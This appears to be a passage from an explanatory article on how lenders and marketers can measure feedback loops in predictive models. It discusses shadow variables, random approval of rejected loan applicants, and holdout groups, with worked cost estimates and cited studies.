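Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, argues that lenders' own data often can't correct for unrecorded reasons for lending decisions. One standard correction needs a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision. Bücker reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank from a study he co-wrote in 2013, which used the applicant's months at the current address as its shadow variable. This had almost no influence on acceptance, but it also barely predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The estimated odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for good risks as for bad ones with the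 same recorded characteristics, but the approximate 95% range ran from 1.6 to about 630,000.

Bücker found no usable shadow variable in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014 either. Bücker explains that a lender selecting applicants by predicted repayment will use every characteristic that improves the prediction, so any characteristic informative enough for the correction has already influenced the decision. The gains at Monedo are consistent with this, because a method can improve predictions without identifying the true default rate of rejected applicants.

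### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can avoid most of these assumptions by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested two machine-learning methods on three real datasets and found that approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to diagnose the feedback loop at almost no cost. Approving none of them gave the highest accuracy, but approving some improved the quality of the rejections. A team that looked only at accuracy would therefore stop the random approvals.

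In the invented example, the lender would need about 150 trial loans to self-employed applicants for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their default rate from 15% to 8%. The trial would lose $30 per loan, or $4,500 in total, if the rate were still 15%, and would earn about $6,000 if it had fallen to 8%. At a trial rate of 5%, the lender would need 3,000 self-employed applicants and then have to wait a year for the outcomes.

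The cost can be much higher for a lender with riskier applicants. Monedo had accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. That acceptance rate and the bad-loan rates of 66% and 39% imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have fallen into arrears. Random approval also leaves those borrowers with debts they can't repay. A lender can limit the harm by making smaller trial loans or favouring applicants just below the cutoff, but it then learns less about everyone else.

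Random approvals don't reveal how a prediction itself affects repayment. To measure that, the lender whose model had settled at a default rate of 8% would have to charge some randomly chosen borrowers the basic interest rate. Their default rate of 4% would show that the lender's pricing had caused half of the defaults. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) makes the general case for keeping such a group. Without one, an analyst who updates a useful risk score sees only outcomes that the score has already altered. However, people in the group forgo any benefit from the score.

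### Holdout groups in marketing

A marketing holdout is a randomly chosen group that receives no offer and whose purchases show how many customers would have bought anyway. Suppose a shop sends an offer to most of its customers, and 6% of recipients buy, but 5% would have bought without it. A model trained only on the recipients would learn to find likely buyers, including many whom the offer doesn't influence.

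If the shop held out 10,000 customers, it could estimate the offer's effect at 1 percentage point, give or take about 0.5. It would lose about 100 sales, or $5,000 at a profit of $50 each, less what it saved on sending offers. If it held out 1,000, it would lose only about 10 sales, but the margin of error would grow to 1.4 points, so it couldn't tell whether the offer worked.

Real tests can be just as imprecise. *Test & Roll* (2018) examined 30 holdout tests of a retailer's catalogues from 2013 and 2014. In seven of them, nobody in the holdout group bought anything. The individual estimates were very imprecise, but pooling results across tests helped.

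Some firms keep a global holdout, a group of customers who never receive marketing messages. According to *Validation of massively-parallel adaptive testing using dynamic control matching* (2023), a global holdout can measure the overall benefit of messaging, but it is hard to keep the group comparable with other customers. It is also hard to tell from the holdout whether the latest change to a constantly changing system helped.

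*Affordable Uplift* (2019) proposes giving customers with higher scores a higher chance of an offer while leaving some chance for everyone. This sacrifices fewer sales than a fully random test, and because the firm knows each customer's chance, it can correct for the differences by weighting. However, the few low-scoring customers who receive an offer get large weights, which makes the estimates less precise. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) notes that experiments also take engineering work, so advertisers won't run one for every campaign.

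These marketing tests measure whether an offer changes what customers do, not whether a model gets worse by training on its own choices. The evidence for that feedback loop is therefore weaker in advertising than in credit scoring.
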